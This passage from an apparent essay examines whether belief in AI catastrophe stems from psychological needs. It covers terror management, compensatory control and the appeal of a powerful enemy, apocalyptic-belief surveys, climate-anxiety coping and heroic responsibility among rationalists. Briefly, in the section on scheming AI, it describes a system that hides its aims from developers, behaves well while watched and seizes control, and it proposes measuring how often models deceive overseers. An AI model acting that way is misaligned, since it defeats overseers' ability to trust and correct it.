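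Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022) is less favorable to the theory. The blog, which rechecks the statistics of published psychology, estimated that only 14% of all the tests researchers had run, published or not, would have been significant. In the worst case consistent with that figure, about 90.5 of every 100 tests looked for an effect that didn't exist, and the other 9.5 all detected real effects. At the usual threshold, 5% of the 90.5 would be significant by chance, so about 4.5 of the 14 significant results, or 32%, would be false. The 14% is uncertain, and at the low end of its margin of error as many as 71% of the significant results could be false, and we can't tell which ones.

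Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) have since applied several such methods to between 643 and 825 studies. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that their review may be the "nail in the coffin" for the theory. That verdict may be premature, since the analyses of published results don't rule out a small effect. But terror management theory can't give the argument about AI much support, because its central effect is small at best and has repeatedly failed to appear in large studies. Even if the effect is real, it would more naturally lead people without religious beliefs to reject predictions of extinction than to accept them.

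### Compensatory control and powerful enemies

According to compensatory control theory, people like to think that events have some order, and they usually get part of that sense from their own ability to influence what happens. When they feel they have little control, the theory says they look for order elsewhere, such as in a god who intervenes or a government that keeps things running. An enemy can serve the same need, because several misfortunes seem less random if one hostile person is behind them.

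Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010), in *An Existential Function of Enemyship*, tested this last idea in four studies. In the first, they reminded people of dangers in the outside world. Those who generally felt little control over their lives responded by attributing more influence to a personal enemy.

Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes an experiment with University of Kansas students during the 2008 presidential election. Some students considered statements about how much control they had over important things, such as whether they caught a disease or how the economy affected their job prospects. Others considered their control over trivial things, such as how much television they watched. The students who had thought about disease and jobs were more inclined to believe that opponents of their preferred candidate were tampering with voting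 machines.

In the third study, some students read that the government was coping well with the recession and that crime was falling, and others read the opposite. They then said whether a friend, an enemy or chance was the most likely cause of each of a list of hypothetical events. Those who had read that the government was failing more often blamed a personal enemy for bad events. Sullivan told Pacific Standard that people who saw the wider system as orderly responded to a loss of control by putting more faith in the government instead.

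In the fourth study, among people whose sense of control had been threatened, those who thought about an enemy whose power was ambiguous saw less risk in the world around them and felt more in control. This is the most interesting result for belief in AI catastrophe, because it measures the psychological benefit that believing in an enemy is supposed to bring.

Karen Douglas, a social psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, suggests in Scientific American's *Psychology Reveals the Comforts of the Apocalypse* that a feeling of powerlessness, often combined with mistrust of authority, connects belief in conspiracy theories with apocalyptic belief. But not everyone who expects the end feels powerless. In research reported by the UCI School of Social Ecology, both religious and non-religious people thought humans had an important part in the fate of the species.

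### Is a scheming AI a comforting enemy?

AI might cause a catastrophe in several ways. In one, which researchers call scheming, a system learns to hide its real aims from its developers, behaves well while they are watching, and takes control when it gets the chance. In another, companies race each other, people hand more and more decisions to software they don't understand, and a disaster follows that no person or AI system intended.

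Both would be terrible, but only the scheming AI would cause harm deliberately. Someone who feels helpless about rapid technological change might therefore find it easier to bear, because it combines many vague dangers into one opponent. *Searching for the root of all evil*, a later chapter on political enemies, includes conspiracy theories in which a single individual secretly controls large parts of society. A superhuman AI could fill that role without anyone exaggerating its abilities, since it is very powerful by definition.

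This conjecture is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a need for an enemy raises people's estimate of the overall risk. In the fourth enemyship study, people who thought about an enemy saw *less* risk elsewhere. If the same thing happened with AI, someone who gave 10% each to a scheming AI and an unintended disaster might respond to that need by shifting to 15% and 5%, leaving the total at about 20%. Enemyship would then distort how people imagine the catastrophe and how they try to prevent it. A researcher could test this by threatening people's sense of control and then asking for the two probabilities separately.

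Whether AI systems scheme is a question about how they behave, so researchers can investigate it without knowing anything about the psychology of people who believe in AI catastrophe. They can give a system a goal, create a situation in which deceiving its overseers would help it reach that goal, and record how often it deceives them. MIRI's argument also starts from the kind of AI that companies are trying to build, not from a wish for an opponent. Someone who longs for an enemy may read too much into an ambiguous experiment, but other people can examine the same record.

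The wish to feel in control can also make catastrophe harder to believe in. A person who finds it unbearable that a machine might have aims of its own can take comfort in thinking of AI as a tool that people can always switch off. If we suspect that believers in catastrophe need an enemy, we should also suspect that sceptics need this reassurance.

A superhuman AI may not make a satisfying enemy. In Pacific Standard's account of the theory, an enemy appeals to people because they can define it, analyse it and perhaps defeat it. But MIRI expects that a superhuman system with the wrong goals would win. Believing in an opponent that can outthink every human seems more likely to reduce a person's sense of control than to restore it.

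Other people might meet the need for an enemy better than AI does. Someone who fears AI can campaign against the head of an AI company and be angry with him, but it's difficult to be angry with a system that doesn't exist yet. Motro and Sullivan, in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, propose that anger towards an enemy affects how much control people feel when something makes them anxious. If the need for enemies influences this debate at all, we might see it more clearly in what people believe about each other than in what they believe about machines.

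### Evidence on control, and on attitudes to AI

The broader research on compensatory control also has replication problems. One influential claim was that people who feel they lack control start to see patterns in random noise. In a series of experiments published in 2018, the psychologists Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder found that manipulating people's sense of control didn't make them see more of these patterns.

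In the same year, Suzanne Hoogeveen, who later led the reanalysis of the mortality-salience data, published a registered replication of another well-known finding, that a threat to personal control strengthens belief in a God who controls events. Her co-authors included Aaron Kay, who had led the original research. They tested 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found evidence against the effect in both countries. Americans who generally felt less control did believe more in a controlling God, but making people feel less control for a few minutes didn't strengthen that belief.

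Belief in conspiracies is closer to what the enemyship studies examined, because a conspiracy is planned by someone. In a 2020 meta-analysis of the available experiments, Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt found no reliable overall effect of lacking control on belief in conspiracies.

None of these projects repeated the enemyship experiments, so those results may still hold. But the results depend on the same assumption, that a brief exercise can lower people's sense of control enough to change what they believe about the world. There may also be more failures than have been published. *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat* is a self-described file-drawer report, a format for publishing studies that would otherwise have remained unpublished.

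The exercises may be too weak. Thinking about disease for five minutes is nothing like spending years in an industry that seems to be changing faster than anyone can manage, and the American correlation with belief in God fits that explanation. But a long-term correlation has the same problem as the case of the programmer whose pride was hurt when an AI system outperformed her. People who feel they have no control over AI may be responding to a need for order, or they may be right about their lack of control.

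Recent work on AI mostly studies the opposite direction, from a perceived threat to a loss of control. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports three experiments on how people respond to robots. The first tested whether reading about the threat of robots would lower 270 Chinese participants' sense of control and make them prefer a stricter social hierarchy. Yu, one of the researchers, says that perceived threats from robots can push people towards more unequal arrangements, and that the effect is weaker when people believe society can manage robots well. This is an example of compensatory control on a subject close to AI. But in these experiments the search for order follows the threat, so they fit the side-effect claim better than inflation. They also suggest that a frightened person may look for a strong authority before looking for an enemy.

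*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) studied people's tendency to avoid gloomy thoughts about AI and their locus of control, or how far they think their own actions determine what happens to them. The researchers expected people who dislike risk to avoid such thoughts less, but found that risk aversion and avoidance were largely unrelated. *God or the Machine?* examined religious belief and anxiety about AI in 1,021 Chileans, and religious belief and the perception of AI as a threat in 411 religious Americans. Surveys like these can show which people worry about AI, but not whether fear of death or a lack of control made them worry.

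Compensatory control theory is still the more useful of the two for thinking about AI, because it predicts specifically which kind of catastrophe people will find easier to believe in. So far, the support for the claim that people believe in scheming AI because they need an enemy consists of four studies from 2010, and several attempts to replicate related effects have failed.

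## What do surveys show about people who find purpose in a global threat?

In the experiments on death and control, researchers tried to change people's feelings for a few minutes and then checked whether their beliefs changed too. Surveys are weaker evidence of causes than good experiments, but they can cover beliefs that people have held for years. Psychologists have surveyed people who expect the world to end and young people who worry about climate change. Some people in each group think that something terrible may happen and that they have a part to play in it.

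### Expecting the end of the world

Most earlier research on apocalyptic belief asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, wanted more detail, and developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. It has five dimensions:

- closeness: how soon the end will come
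- human cause: whether people will bring it about
- divine cause: whether God or another supernatural force will
- personal control: how much influence the respondent has over it
- emotional valence: whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the 25 questions measure something distinct from pessimism, fatalism or anxiety about death.

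Billet and his colleagues then preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and surveyed 1,409 Americans. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each person answered questions about one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They said how severe the risk was, how far they could tolerate its effects, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that the extreme actions were spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

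Overall, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. That belief is much broader than a belief in AI catastrophe. Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a transformation that may lead to utopia. Younger people were more likely to agree. That might reflect a search for purpose early in life, but they also have more years left in which the world could end.

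People who thought the end was close, or that humans would cause it, rated global risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. People who expected a divine cause were less willing to support such action, perhaps because they doubted that anyone could stop God's plan.

Billet's respondents who thought the end was near tended to support drastic measures rather than give up, although agreeing to such measures in a questionnaire doesn't require anyone to act. By contrast, a University of Michigan blog post notes research in which people who were pessimistic about their own futures were less politically engaged.

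Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end would turn out well tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but also gave more support to extreme action against it. This combination puzzled the researchers. It may be partly because the extreme actions listed included overthrowing the social order, which someone who hopes for a new world might favor whether or not it reduces any risk.

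These patterns remained when Billet and his colleagues controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, and conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism didn't explain them either. StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in perceived severity and 16% of the variation in tolerance. That is a lot for a survey of attitudes, but some of it is almost automatic, because a person who expects nuclear war to end the world soon would be inconsistent if they called it a minor risk.

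The survey also can't show that apocalyptic beliefs change how people see a risk. In *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs*, Jankowski, Sik and Job (2025) tested the similar idea that seeing the world as fixed, or as something humans can change, affects attitudes to Covid-19 and to an imaginary pandemic. They found no support for a causal effect in five online studies with 1,663 people.

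### Personal control and the purpose motive

Of the five dimensions, personal control is the closest to a heroic role. People who felt they had some control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic government and economic interventions, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*. Billet told DW that people who think their actions matter and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others. If so, having a role brings a psychological benefit that might help a frightening belief persist.

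The inflation claim also requires that wanting a role makes the danger look bigger. If it did, we might expect people with more personal control to rate risks as more severe, but Petrova links greater severity only to closeness and human cause. This is weak evidence against inflation, because the questionnaire measures how much influence people think they have, and someone can badly want influence while feeling they have none. Wood and Hales found that wanting things like respect and having them were related to extremism in opposite directions, so a survey that measures only one of them could easily miss the motive.

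The nonreligious respondents are the most useful comparison for AI, since MIRI's argument involves no god and nothing good after the catastrophe. They thought the end of the world was further off than the religious groups did, and they didn't see it as a good thing.

This rules out one kind of reward for most of them. An evangelical may look forward to the world that comes after the end, but a secular person who expects extinction has to find any reward before it. It also counts slightly against the idea that people turn to apocalyptic beliefs to replace the purpose religion used to provide, because we would then expect nonreligious people to think the end was closer. But many nonreligious people have plenty of purpose in their lives, and we can learn little from the whole group's average about the minority who do expect the end soon.

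The study provides even less evidence about AI in particular. Because it covered five types of risk, only around 280 people would have answered questions about technology, and that category combined AI with disinformation.

### Threatening people's sense of meaning

In a conference poster, *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge (2019) came closer to testing the inflation claim. They measured how meaningful 141 students found their lives, then threatened some students' sense of meaning and strengthened that of others. They then asked all the students to respond to an article about the apocalypse, including whether it made a world-ending event in their lifetime seem "a realistic possibility".

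Students whose lives felt less meaningful believed in the apocalypse more if their sense of meaning had been threatened than if they had done an exercise to strengthen it. Students who already had a strong sense of meaning showed no such difference. The comparison had no neutral group, so the threat may have raised belief or the exercise may have lowered it. Either would suggest that a need for meaning can affect how likely the end of the world seems, as a critic of AI safety would predict.

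The result needs a larger, preregistered replication, as Kaslon and colleagues suggest. The mortality-salience effect had far more published support, yet large replications of it found little or nothing. The team's second study, with 206 students, was also less successful. They expected a threat to meaning to make cynical students more supportive of preparing for doomsday. It didn't, but it did make the least cynical students less supportive.

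Good's (2026) master's thesis, *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism*, reports a later experiment that varied whether people focused on gaining something good or avoiding something bad, and whether they thought in abstract or concrete terms. Neither had a significant effect on belief in an imminent apocalypse. This suggests that short exercises don't easily change these beliefs, but it isn't a failed replication of the poster, because Good didn't manipulate meaning.

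### Three ways of coping with climate change

Research on climate change is more informative about how people respond to a threat once they believe in it. Maria Ojala, a Swedish researcher, has studied how children and young adults cope with climate change.

Psychologists have traditionally distinguished between trying to solve a problem and trying to relieve the bad feelings it causes. Someone worried about climate change might look for ways to help, which is problem-focused coping, or might decide that the scientists are exaggerating. Ojala was interested in a third response, meaning-focused coping, in which people accept that the threat is real but find value, trust or hope in facing it. Earlier research had found this especially important for people who can't remove the source of their stress but still have to stay involved, such as those caring for a dying partner. Climate change is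 similar, because nobody can solve it alone or quickly.

The review *Understanding the Spectrum of Anxiety Responses to Climate Change* describes one of her studies, which asked open-ended questions of 348 Swedes in three groups with average ages of about 12, 16 and 23. Some played down the threat or distracted themselves. Others found hope by taking a historical perspective, or by trusting scientists, politicians, environmentalists or God.

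In *How do children cope with global climate change*, Ojala (2012) then measured these strategies in 293 twelve-year-olds. For problem-focused coping, she asked whether they looked for information about what they could do, or talked to family and friends about how to help. The statements for playing the threat down included "Nothing serious will happen during my lifetime". The table gives her correlations, with a dash where there was no significant one.

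| | Problem-focused coping | Meaning-focused coping | Playing the threat down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that they, or people together, can help | 0.51 | 0.43 | −0.39 |
| Environmentally friendly behaviour | 0.70 | 0.29 | −0.38 |
| Optimism about climate change | 0.18 | 0.61 | – |
| Sense of purpose in life | 0.31 | 0.13 | – |
| Anxious and depressed feelings | 0.19 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Satisfaction with life | – | 0.22 | – |

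The children who used more problem-focused coping, which means looking for solutions, did more for the environment but also felt more anxious and depressed. They worried more about climate change, and once Ojala took that worry into account, the link between this kind of coping and those feelings disappeared. Looking for solutions may have increased their worry, or they may have looked for solutions because they were already worried.

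Meaning-focused coping seemed to protect children who used problem-focused coping. Among children who did little meaning-focused coping, those who used more problem-focused coping had clearly more anxious and depressed feelings, but there was no reliable connection among children who did a lot of it. A sense of purpose had a similar effect, except that among children who used little problem-focused coping, those with more purpose felt worse. Ojala suspects that this exception was a chance result.

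Children who played down the threat of climate change tended to feel slightly better and do less about it. Ojala infers that playing it down is a way of managing emotions and not just a "cold" judgement. If she is right, some people talk themselves into a lower estimate of the danger because it is more comfortable. But a correlation of −0.16 doesn't establish that, since a child who had concluded that the danger was small would also have less reason to feel anxious.

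Despite its name, Ojala's meaning-focused coping is quite unlike the purpose motive. Several of the statements that measure it express faith in other people, such as "I trust the politicians", and a child who agrees with them expects someone else to do much of the work. People who want a heroic role would probably prefer to be needed. In Ojala's data, purpose was more strongly linked to problem-focused coping, the strategy that went with more worry, than to meaning-focused coping.

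*Meaning making and fostering radical hope*, a review of research on climate anxiety, warns that problem-focused coping may make people feel too personally responsible, and so lead to guilt or burnout. It also notes that researchers haven't yet validated Ojala's model in other populations of children. An essay on a Tufts University website suggests that the timing of the studies mattered. They took place before the Fridays for Future school strikes, when young people thought mostly about small everyday actions they could take, and this focus may have burdened them too much.

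### Whether action relieves climate anxiety

If that explanation is right, joining other people should help, but surveys taken at one moment show little sign of relief. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that people in the UK who were more anxious about the climate were more likely to take part in activism. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, the more active group was more worried and more confident in its ability to help, but had poorer mental health.

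The closest comparison with AI safety researchers may be the British students in *Climate anxiety, coping strategies and planning for the future* who were taking environmental degrees and considering careers with climate change in mind. They had higher rates of climate anxiety than students of other subjects. Anxious people may be more likely to choose these degrees, or what students learn in them may make them anxious. Neither explanation requires students to exaggerate the danger because they want a purpose.

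In *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) followed 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35 for a year. At the start, the 151 environmental activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing than the 90 other participants, but also more distress about the climate and more disruption to their daily lives because of it.

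After six months, allowing for each person's starting score, the activists and volunteers scored 5.6 points higher than the comparison group on wellbeing and 11.1 points higher on climate hope. They also scored 5.4 points higher on climate distress. By the end of the year, however, their combined score for distress and disruption was 7.9 points lower than the comparison group's, again allowing for starting scores, and their wellbeing was still 2.2 points higher.

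This is encouraging for people who recommend action as a remedy for anxiety, but the study can't show how joining affects people because the activists and volunteers were already involved when it began. Only 53% of the original sample completed the final survey. The six-month survey took place in the summer of the hottest year on record, when some British activists were facing long prison sentences, and Thompson and colleagues think these conditions may have increased distress.

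Hope did not explain the fall in distress. The path through hope was associated with *more* distress and disruption at the end of the year, even though activists and volunteers had less overall. The analysis included only 74 people, so it's easy to read too much into this result, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that hopeful people have stopped taking the threat seriously.

Some participants also kept journals. One activist described trying to become "the most powerful force for wildlife and the environment" possible, language about as heroic as any that critics could quote from AI safety researchers. The same person said that "the curse of knowledge" had turned passion into action. In this account the knowledge came before the role, which fits the side-effect claim, though it is one person's memory of their own motives. People who weren't involved often described feeling powerless,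 and one admitted to no longer thinking about climate change much.

There is less experimental evidence. Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, randomly assigned 932 adolescents to watch a short positive, negative or control video. The positive group improved on 6 of 11 questions about hope, the control group on 2 and the negative group on none. The differences on individual questions about anxiety and intended actions weren't statistically significant. *Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change*, the plan for a trial with rural children, calls the evidence on treatments for climate distress scant.

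### Overrating a threat or being able to face it

People who find purpose in a threat often seem to take it more seriously than others do. A critic could say that they need the threat to be large, while a defender could say that they can face it because they have something to do about it, whereas others protect themselves by not thinking about it.

Having a role in preventing AI catastrophe could inflate people's estimates of the danger, or lacking one could lead people to play it down. Both explanations predict the same gap between the two groups. Suppose a careful reader of the arguments would put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If people with a role say 17% and people without one say 10%, the role has inflated the estimate. If the figures are 10% and 3%, the people without a role are playing the danger down. A survey comparing the groups would find a seven-point difference in both cases.

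The climate research gives the defender some support. The review *Eco-anxiety in children* cites two studies in which young people who were more hopeful also worried more, so hope doesn't seem to depend on denying the problem. Ojala's results fit the idea that some people look away to feel better. The critic's best evidence is the poster by Kaslon and colleagues, who at least tried to change people's need for meaning and see what happened to their beliefs.

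But people's worry or distress may not match how likely they think a danger is. Someone can be terrified of a danger they consider unlikely, for example. The climate studies measured how people felt and what they did, without checking whether they believed the danger was greater than the science suggests. Surveys of AI experts usually measure how likely the experts think catastrophe is, but not what their work means to them.

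A Swedish twelve-year-old can change her mind about climate change without risking a career or most of her friends, but someone who works on AI may not be able to change their mind about its dangers so easily. So if purpose makes beliefs persist, the effect could be much stronger among people who work on AI than in any of these samples, and these surveys wouldn't show it.

Climate change would be a good topic for testing the two explanations against each other, because people's beliefs can be compared with published projections. A researcher could ask people how much they expect sea levels to rise by 2100 and how much of their sense of purpose comes from the problem. If purpose inflates beliefs, the people who get the most purpose from climate change should overestimate the rise. If purpose helps people accept the facts, their estimates should be roughly right and other people's should be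 too low.

There is no agreed probability of AI catastrophe to use as a standard, but the researcher could use smaller questions that will soon have answers. For example, safety researchers and other AI researchers could each predict how often a new model will deceive its overseers in a test, before the laboratory publishes the result. The researcher would need to repeat this over many tests, since anyone can be wrong once, and include tests with reassuring results.

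## What is heroic responsibility, and what does it do to those who take it on?

Surveys of people facing a global threat mostly measure how they feel about it. Many people who work on AI risk also have an explicit ideal of how much responsibility one person should take on, and some have written about what happened when they tried to live by it.

Many of them are rationalists or effective altruists, two communities that overlap. The rationalists came together around the Sequences, a series of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to think more clearly. Effective altruists try to work out where their money and effort will do the most good, and many have decided that reducing the risk from AI is one of the best uses of both.

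LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* defines the ideal as "the responsibility to get the job done no matter what", without passing any of it to others. The name comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. In chapter 75, Hermione is trying to protect other girls from bullies, and Harry objects to the idea that her job is done once she has told Professor McGonagall. If the bullying goes on, he says, it is still Hermione's fault. He won't accept the excuse that she followed the rules, that someone else was in charge, or even that she tried her best.

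A person's role usually limits what they are responsible for. A lab technician who reports a fault to the safety officer has usually done what the job requires. Under heroic responsibility, the technician also has to make sure the officer acts, and find another way to get the fault fixed if the officer doesn't. No institution can guarantee that advanced AI will be safe, so people who apply this standard to AI can never say they have done their part.

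Harry is a fictional boy, and readers disagree about how far Yudkowsky endorses what Harry says and about whether heroic responsibility is a good ideal. LessWrong's collection of essays on the subject runs from 2008 to 2026 and includes both "Shut up and do the impossible!" and "Against responsibility".

### Who is allowed to try?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Hero Licensing*, defends people who attempt more than their standing seems to justify. The essay is an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when he has just started his Harry Potter novel. A visitor from 2014 says it will have more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on a site with over 500,000 such stories. The younger Yudkowsky says he would have given that much success a 10% chance. A sceptic called Pat Modesto thinks 0.1% would be generous, since Yudkowsky has never written a Harry Potter story before and hasn't read all the original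 books.

Yudkowsky accuses Pat of "demanding to see my hero license", which means expecting people to have high status before they try anything ambitious. He argues that the same objection could be made against any important new project, including those that succeed.

He has a point, but he also chose an example he knew had turned out well. People who ignored a Pat and failed are less likely to write about it. To show that his 10% wasn't overconfident, he mentions a test in which he gave ten ranges, each of which he was 90% sure contained the right answer, and nine of them did. Someone whose ranges were right only 70% of the time would get at least nine right in about one test in seven. He also describes making many informal predictions and bets, which is better practice, though he admits he isn't systematic about it.

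The essay is about confidence in one's own abilities, so it offers little evidence about whether a wish for heroism makes people exaggerate the danger from AI. Yudkowsky says that he thinks about the work, not himself, and that worrying about whether he is good enough would only distract him. That may be true, but people can concentrate entirely on a task they originally chose because it would make them important.

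### How large stakes become a personal duty

The case for devoting one's life to AI risk often begins with expected impact, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, and that a thousand people could reduce this to 9% by working on it for their whole careers. If they contribute equally, each lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which saves 80,000 lives on average.

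A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, so each hour of work saves one life on average. Spending two hours on a film instead of working would mean two fewer lives saved. If it took 100,000 people to achieve the same reduction, each career would save 800 lives, or one for every hundred hours. The argument therefore depends heavily on few people working on the problem. Counting future generations as well makes the numbers far larger.

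This calculation establishes a duty only if we also assume that people must do as much good as they can, and many people think that saving lives on this scale is admirable but optional. Heroic responsibility goes further, because Harry's rule makes each worker responsible for the whole result, while each worker's share in the calculation is only a thousandth.

In *Hero Licensing*, Pat asks whether Yudkowsky would say his project is so important that even a 0.0001% chance of success makes it worthwhile. Yudkowsky replies, "I never say that". He prefers plans that would help in the future he actually expects. He is the person most associated with heroic responsibility, but he rejects one of the easiest arguments for it, which is to multiply a tiny chance of success by an enormous benefit.

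People who want to matter could distort this calculation by overestimating the danger (the inflation claim), how much anyone can reduce it, or how much depends on them personally. Heroic responsibility seems most likely to encourage the last mistake, and researchers would miss it if they surveyed people only about the probability of catastrophe.

### A reason to get out of bed

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk, August 2025) reports interviews with ten people associated with groups on the edge of the rationalist community, some of which had become abusive. Brennan, a rationalist, thinks the Sequences implicitly promise that readers who learn to think well can solve their own problems and join a "small elite" that shapes the future of humanity. Brennan says this isn't true, but that many people arrive hoping for it. They want an authority they can trust to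 improve them and then give them a part in the plan to save the world.

Brennan also says that this promise appeals most to people with serious problems in their lives. This is some of the most direct testimony for the selection claim, and it comes from an insider with unusual access. But Brennan was investigating groups that had gone wrong, so the article was unlikely to include people who read the Sequences, found them interesting and went back to their jobs.

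Mike Blume, one of the interviewees, had lived in Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. He told Brennan that when he was tired in the morning he would remind himself that "the lightcone depends on me getting out of bed" and learning to program. The lightcone is rationalist slang for the future of the observable universe. His mood and his ability to get things done both improved.

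Blume now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan says is a common path for rationalists. Blume thinks nobody can keep up the earlier intensity forever.

In terms of significance-quest theory, Blume had lost significance and found a way to regain it, but that doesn't tell us why he believed in the danger. Brennan says that Blume sincerely believed in the cause, but doesn't say whether he believed in it before it began to help him. Blume still donates to AI safety now that the future no longer seems to depend on his getting up, which slightly supports the side-effect claim. However, donating still gives him a part to play, though a smaller one.

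Blume's house gave its members practical things to do. They learned to drive, found programming jobs and wrote posts for LessWrong. In the groups that went badly wrong, members spent up to ten hours at a time analysing each other's motives. Brennan thinks practical goals protect people from grandiosity because most of the work of saving the world is dull. Someone who has to fix code or fill in forms soon learns what they can and can't do. People with a vaguer project can go on feeling that they are among the most important people who have ever lived. Brennan says the Zizians, a group linked to six violent deaths, felt this way.

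Yudkowsky himself had argued in a 2007 essay on cults that any group with a cause will tend to become cultish unless its members keep resisting, and that a good cause doesn't protect them. Brennan says Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But he doesn't control what lonely readers hope to get from his book.

Brennan also describes people who expect AI to cause human extinction but don't have the skills to work on the problem. Some are rejected repeatedly, and others drift from one small grant to the next. According to Brennan, they attach themselves to any project that might help. If purpose mainly sustained their belief, we might expect them to decide instead that the danger had been exaggerated, since that would make the rejections hurt less. The belief therefore seems to create a need for a role. However, people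 who changed their minds after being rejected have probably left the community, so Brennan would have been less likely to meet them.

A researcher could avoid this problem by following everyone who applied to a training programme in AI safety. Applicants who only just got in should be much like those who only just missed out. If having a role inflates estimates of the risk, the estimates of those who got in should rise relative to the other group's over the following year. Those who got in would also learn more about AI and make more friends who worry about it, so the researcher would need to record what they learned and whom they met, as well as how much purpose they felt.

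### Burnout

The same sense of purpose has made other people miserable. A former organiser of effective altruist conferences had read that about $800 given to charity could save a child's life. He decided that watching a film when he could have been raising money was in effect killing a child. He worked 12 to 14 hours a day and gave up making art, seeing old friends and calling his mother. When his energy ran out, he went back to films and dancing, but only because he hoped they would make him more productive, and he no longer enjoyed them. He then spent most of three years in a deep depression, partly afraid of recovering because he would have to go back to work.

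He got better after asking himself whether he would still want to rescue a drowning child if nothing he did could make him a bad person. He found that he would, and concluded that he had been using duty to force himself to do what he already wanted to do.

He first felt this duty toward poor children in other countries, and nobody doubts that they are dying. A large problem and the belief that every hour counted were enough to make him feel responsible for everyone, without an exaggerated risk. So we can't infer that someone worried about AI has inflated the probability of catastrophe just because they talk in the same way.

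Effective altruists have offered at least two explanations for burnout. One is that people adopt values they think they ought to have and suppress the ones they actually have, until they can't find the energy to do anything. This explanation makes the purpose motive less plausible for some believers, since it suggests they took on the role under pressure and never found it very rewarding. The other is that people feel responsible for much more than they can control. That would make AI risk especially exhausting, because one person can rarely tell whether their work has made any difference.

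It's hard to say how common burnout is. One effective altruist who had discussed it about twenty times in five years, mostly with established members of the movement, had heard from many people who lost at least a year to it. But people who have burned out are more likely to have that conversation. A useful survey would also include people who left the movement, and would compare burnout rates with those in other demanding jobs, such as social work.

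In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, Holly Elmore describes a milder version of the problem. Elmore campaigns against building superintelligence, and sometimes feels that saving the world is her job and that she could do it if she tried harder. She calls this feeling "a delusion of omnipotence". It attracts her because it implies that she can win, but it also implies that every day without victory is her own failure. When she lets go of it, she usually cries, and soon afterwards feels calm and satisfied with doing what she can.

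Elmore describes someone who overestimates her own control, the error that heroic responsibility seems most likely to cause. Correcting it doesn't make her less worried about AI, and she still thinks everyone could die even if she does her best. We would expect this if her belief in the danger doesn't depend on being the hero. But she still finds purpose in protecting people, so her essay can't show what she would believe without any purpose.

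### The dispute over heroic effort

Some effective altruists think their community should stop encouraging heroic responsibility because it leads people to attempt too much. Suppose a hundred people could each solve 1% of a problem. If each instead tries to solve all of it and manages only 0.01%, 99% remains. Critics also say that people in a hurry to save the world cut corners, and that they neglect management and maintenance because such work rarely looks decisive.

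Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives similar advice even though he thinks AI could make this the most important century in history. Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025) introduces him as working on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more capable models. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes, he tells readers to "jog, don't sprint". He thinks a "time to be a hero" attitude doesn't help and may do harm. He advises readers to find a job that suits them and work about as hard as they would at any other.

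Karnofsky says he has seen people damage their mental health and their judgement by devoting themselves entirely to their work. He thinks their impact depends mainly on which job they choose, how good they are at it and how sound their judgement is. It is also very hard to tell whether work on AI risk is helping, and some of it may be harmful.

The earlier example shows why judgement matters so much. It assumed that a career was certain to help, and so would save 80,000 lives on average. If the career is instead 51% likely to help and 49% likely to do an equal amount of harm, it saves only 1,600 on average. Working 50% more hours would raise that to 2,400, but using better judgement to improve the odds to 60% against 40% would raise it to 16,000 without any extra hours.

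Cold Takes also mentions sceptics who ask why people who believe this is the most important century have hobbies or children. Other critics treat extreme devotion as a sign that people believe because it gives their lives meaning. If critics can take working all night as a sign that people need the danger to be real, and going home at six as a sign that they don't really believe in it, neither habit tells us much about why they hold the belief.

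Defenders of heroic responsibility reply that the world suffers far more from people who do too little. When an overconfident activist causes a scandal, people hear about it, but few notice the good that someone could have done and didn't. Defenders also point to people like Oskar Schindler, who saved more than a thousand Jews during the Holocaust by doing much more than anyone had asked of him. Critics can answer with the eradication of smallpox, which took years of patient work by large numbers of people. These examples can't show how trying to be a hero usually turns out, because nobody has counted everyone who tried, including those who failed or made things worse.

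*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a November 2025 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous Dumbledore's Army, points out that villains take heroic responsibility too. A James Bond villain who sets out to overthrow the world order also pursues an audacious goal without waiting for permission. So do people with good intentions and mistaken beliefs. Someone who races to build powerful AI because they trust nobody else with it may feel just as responsible for the world as someone trying to stop them.

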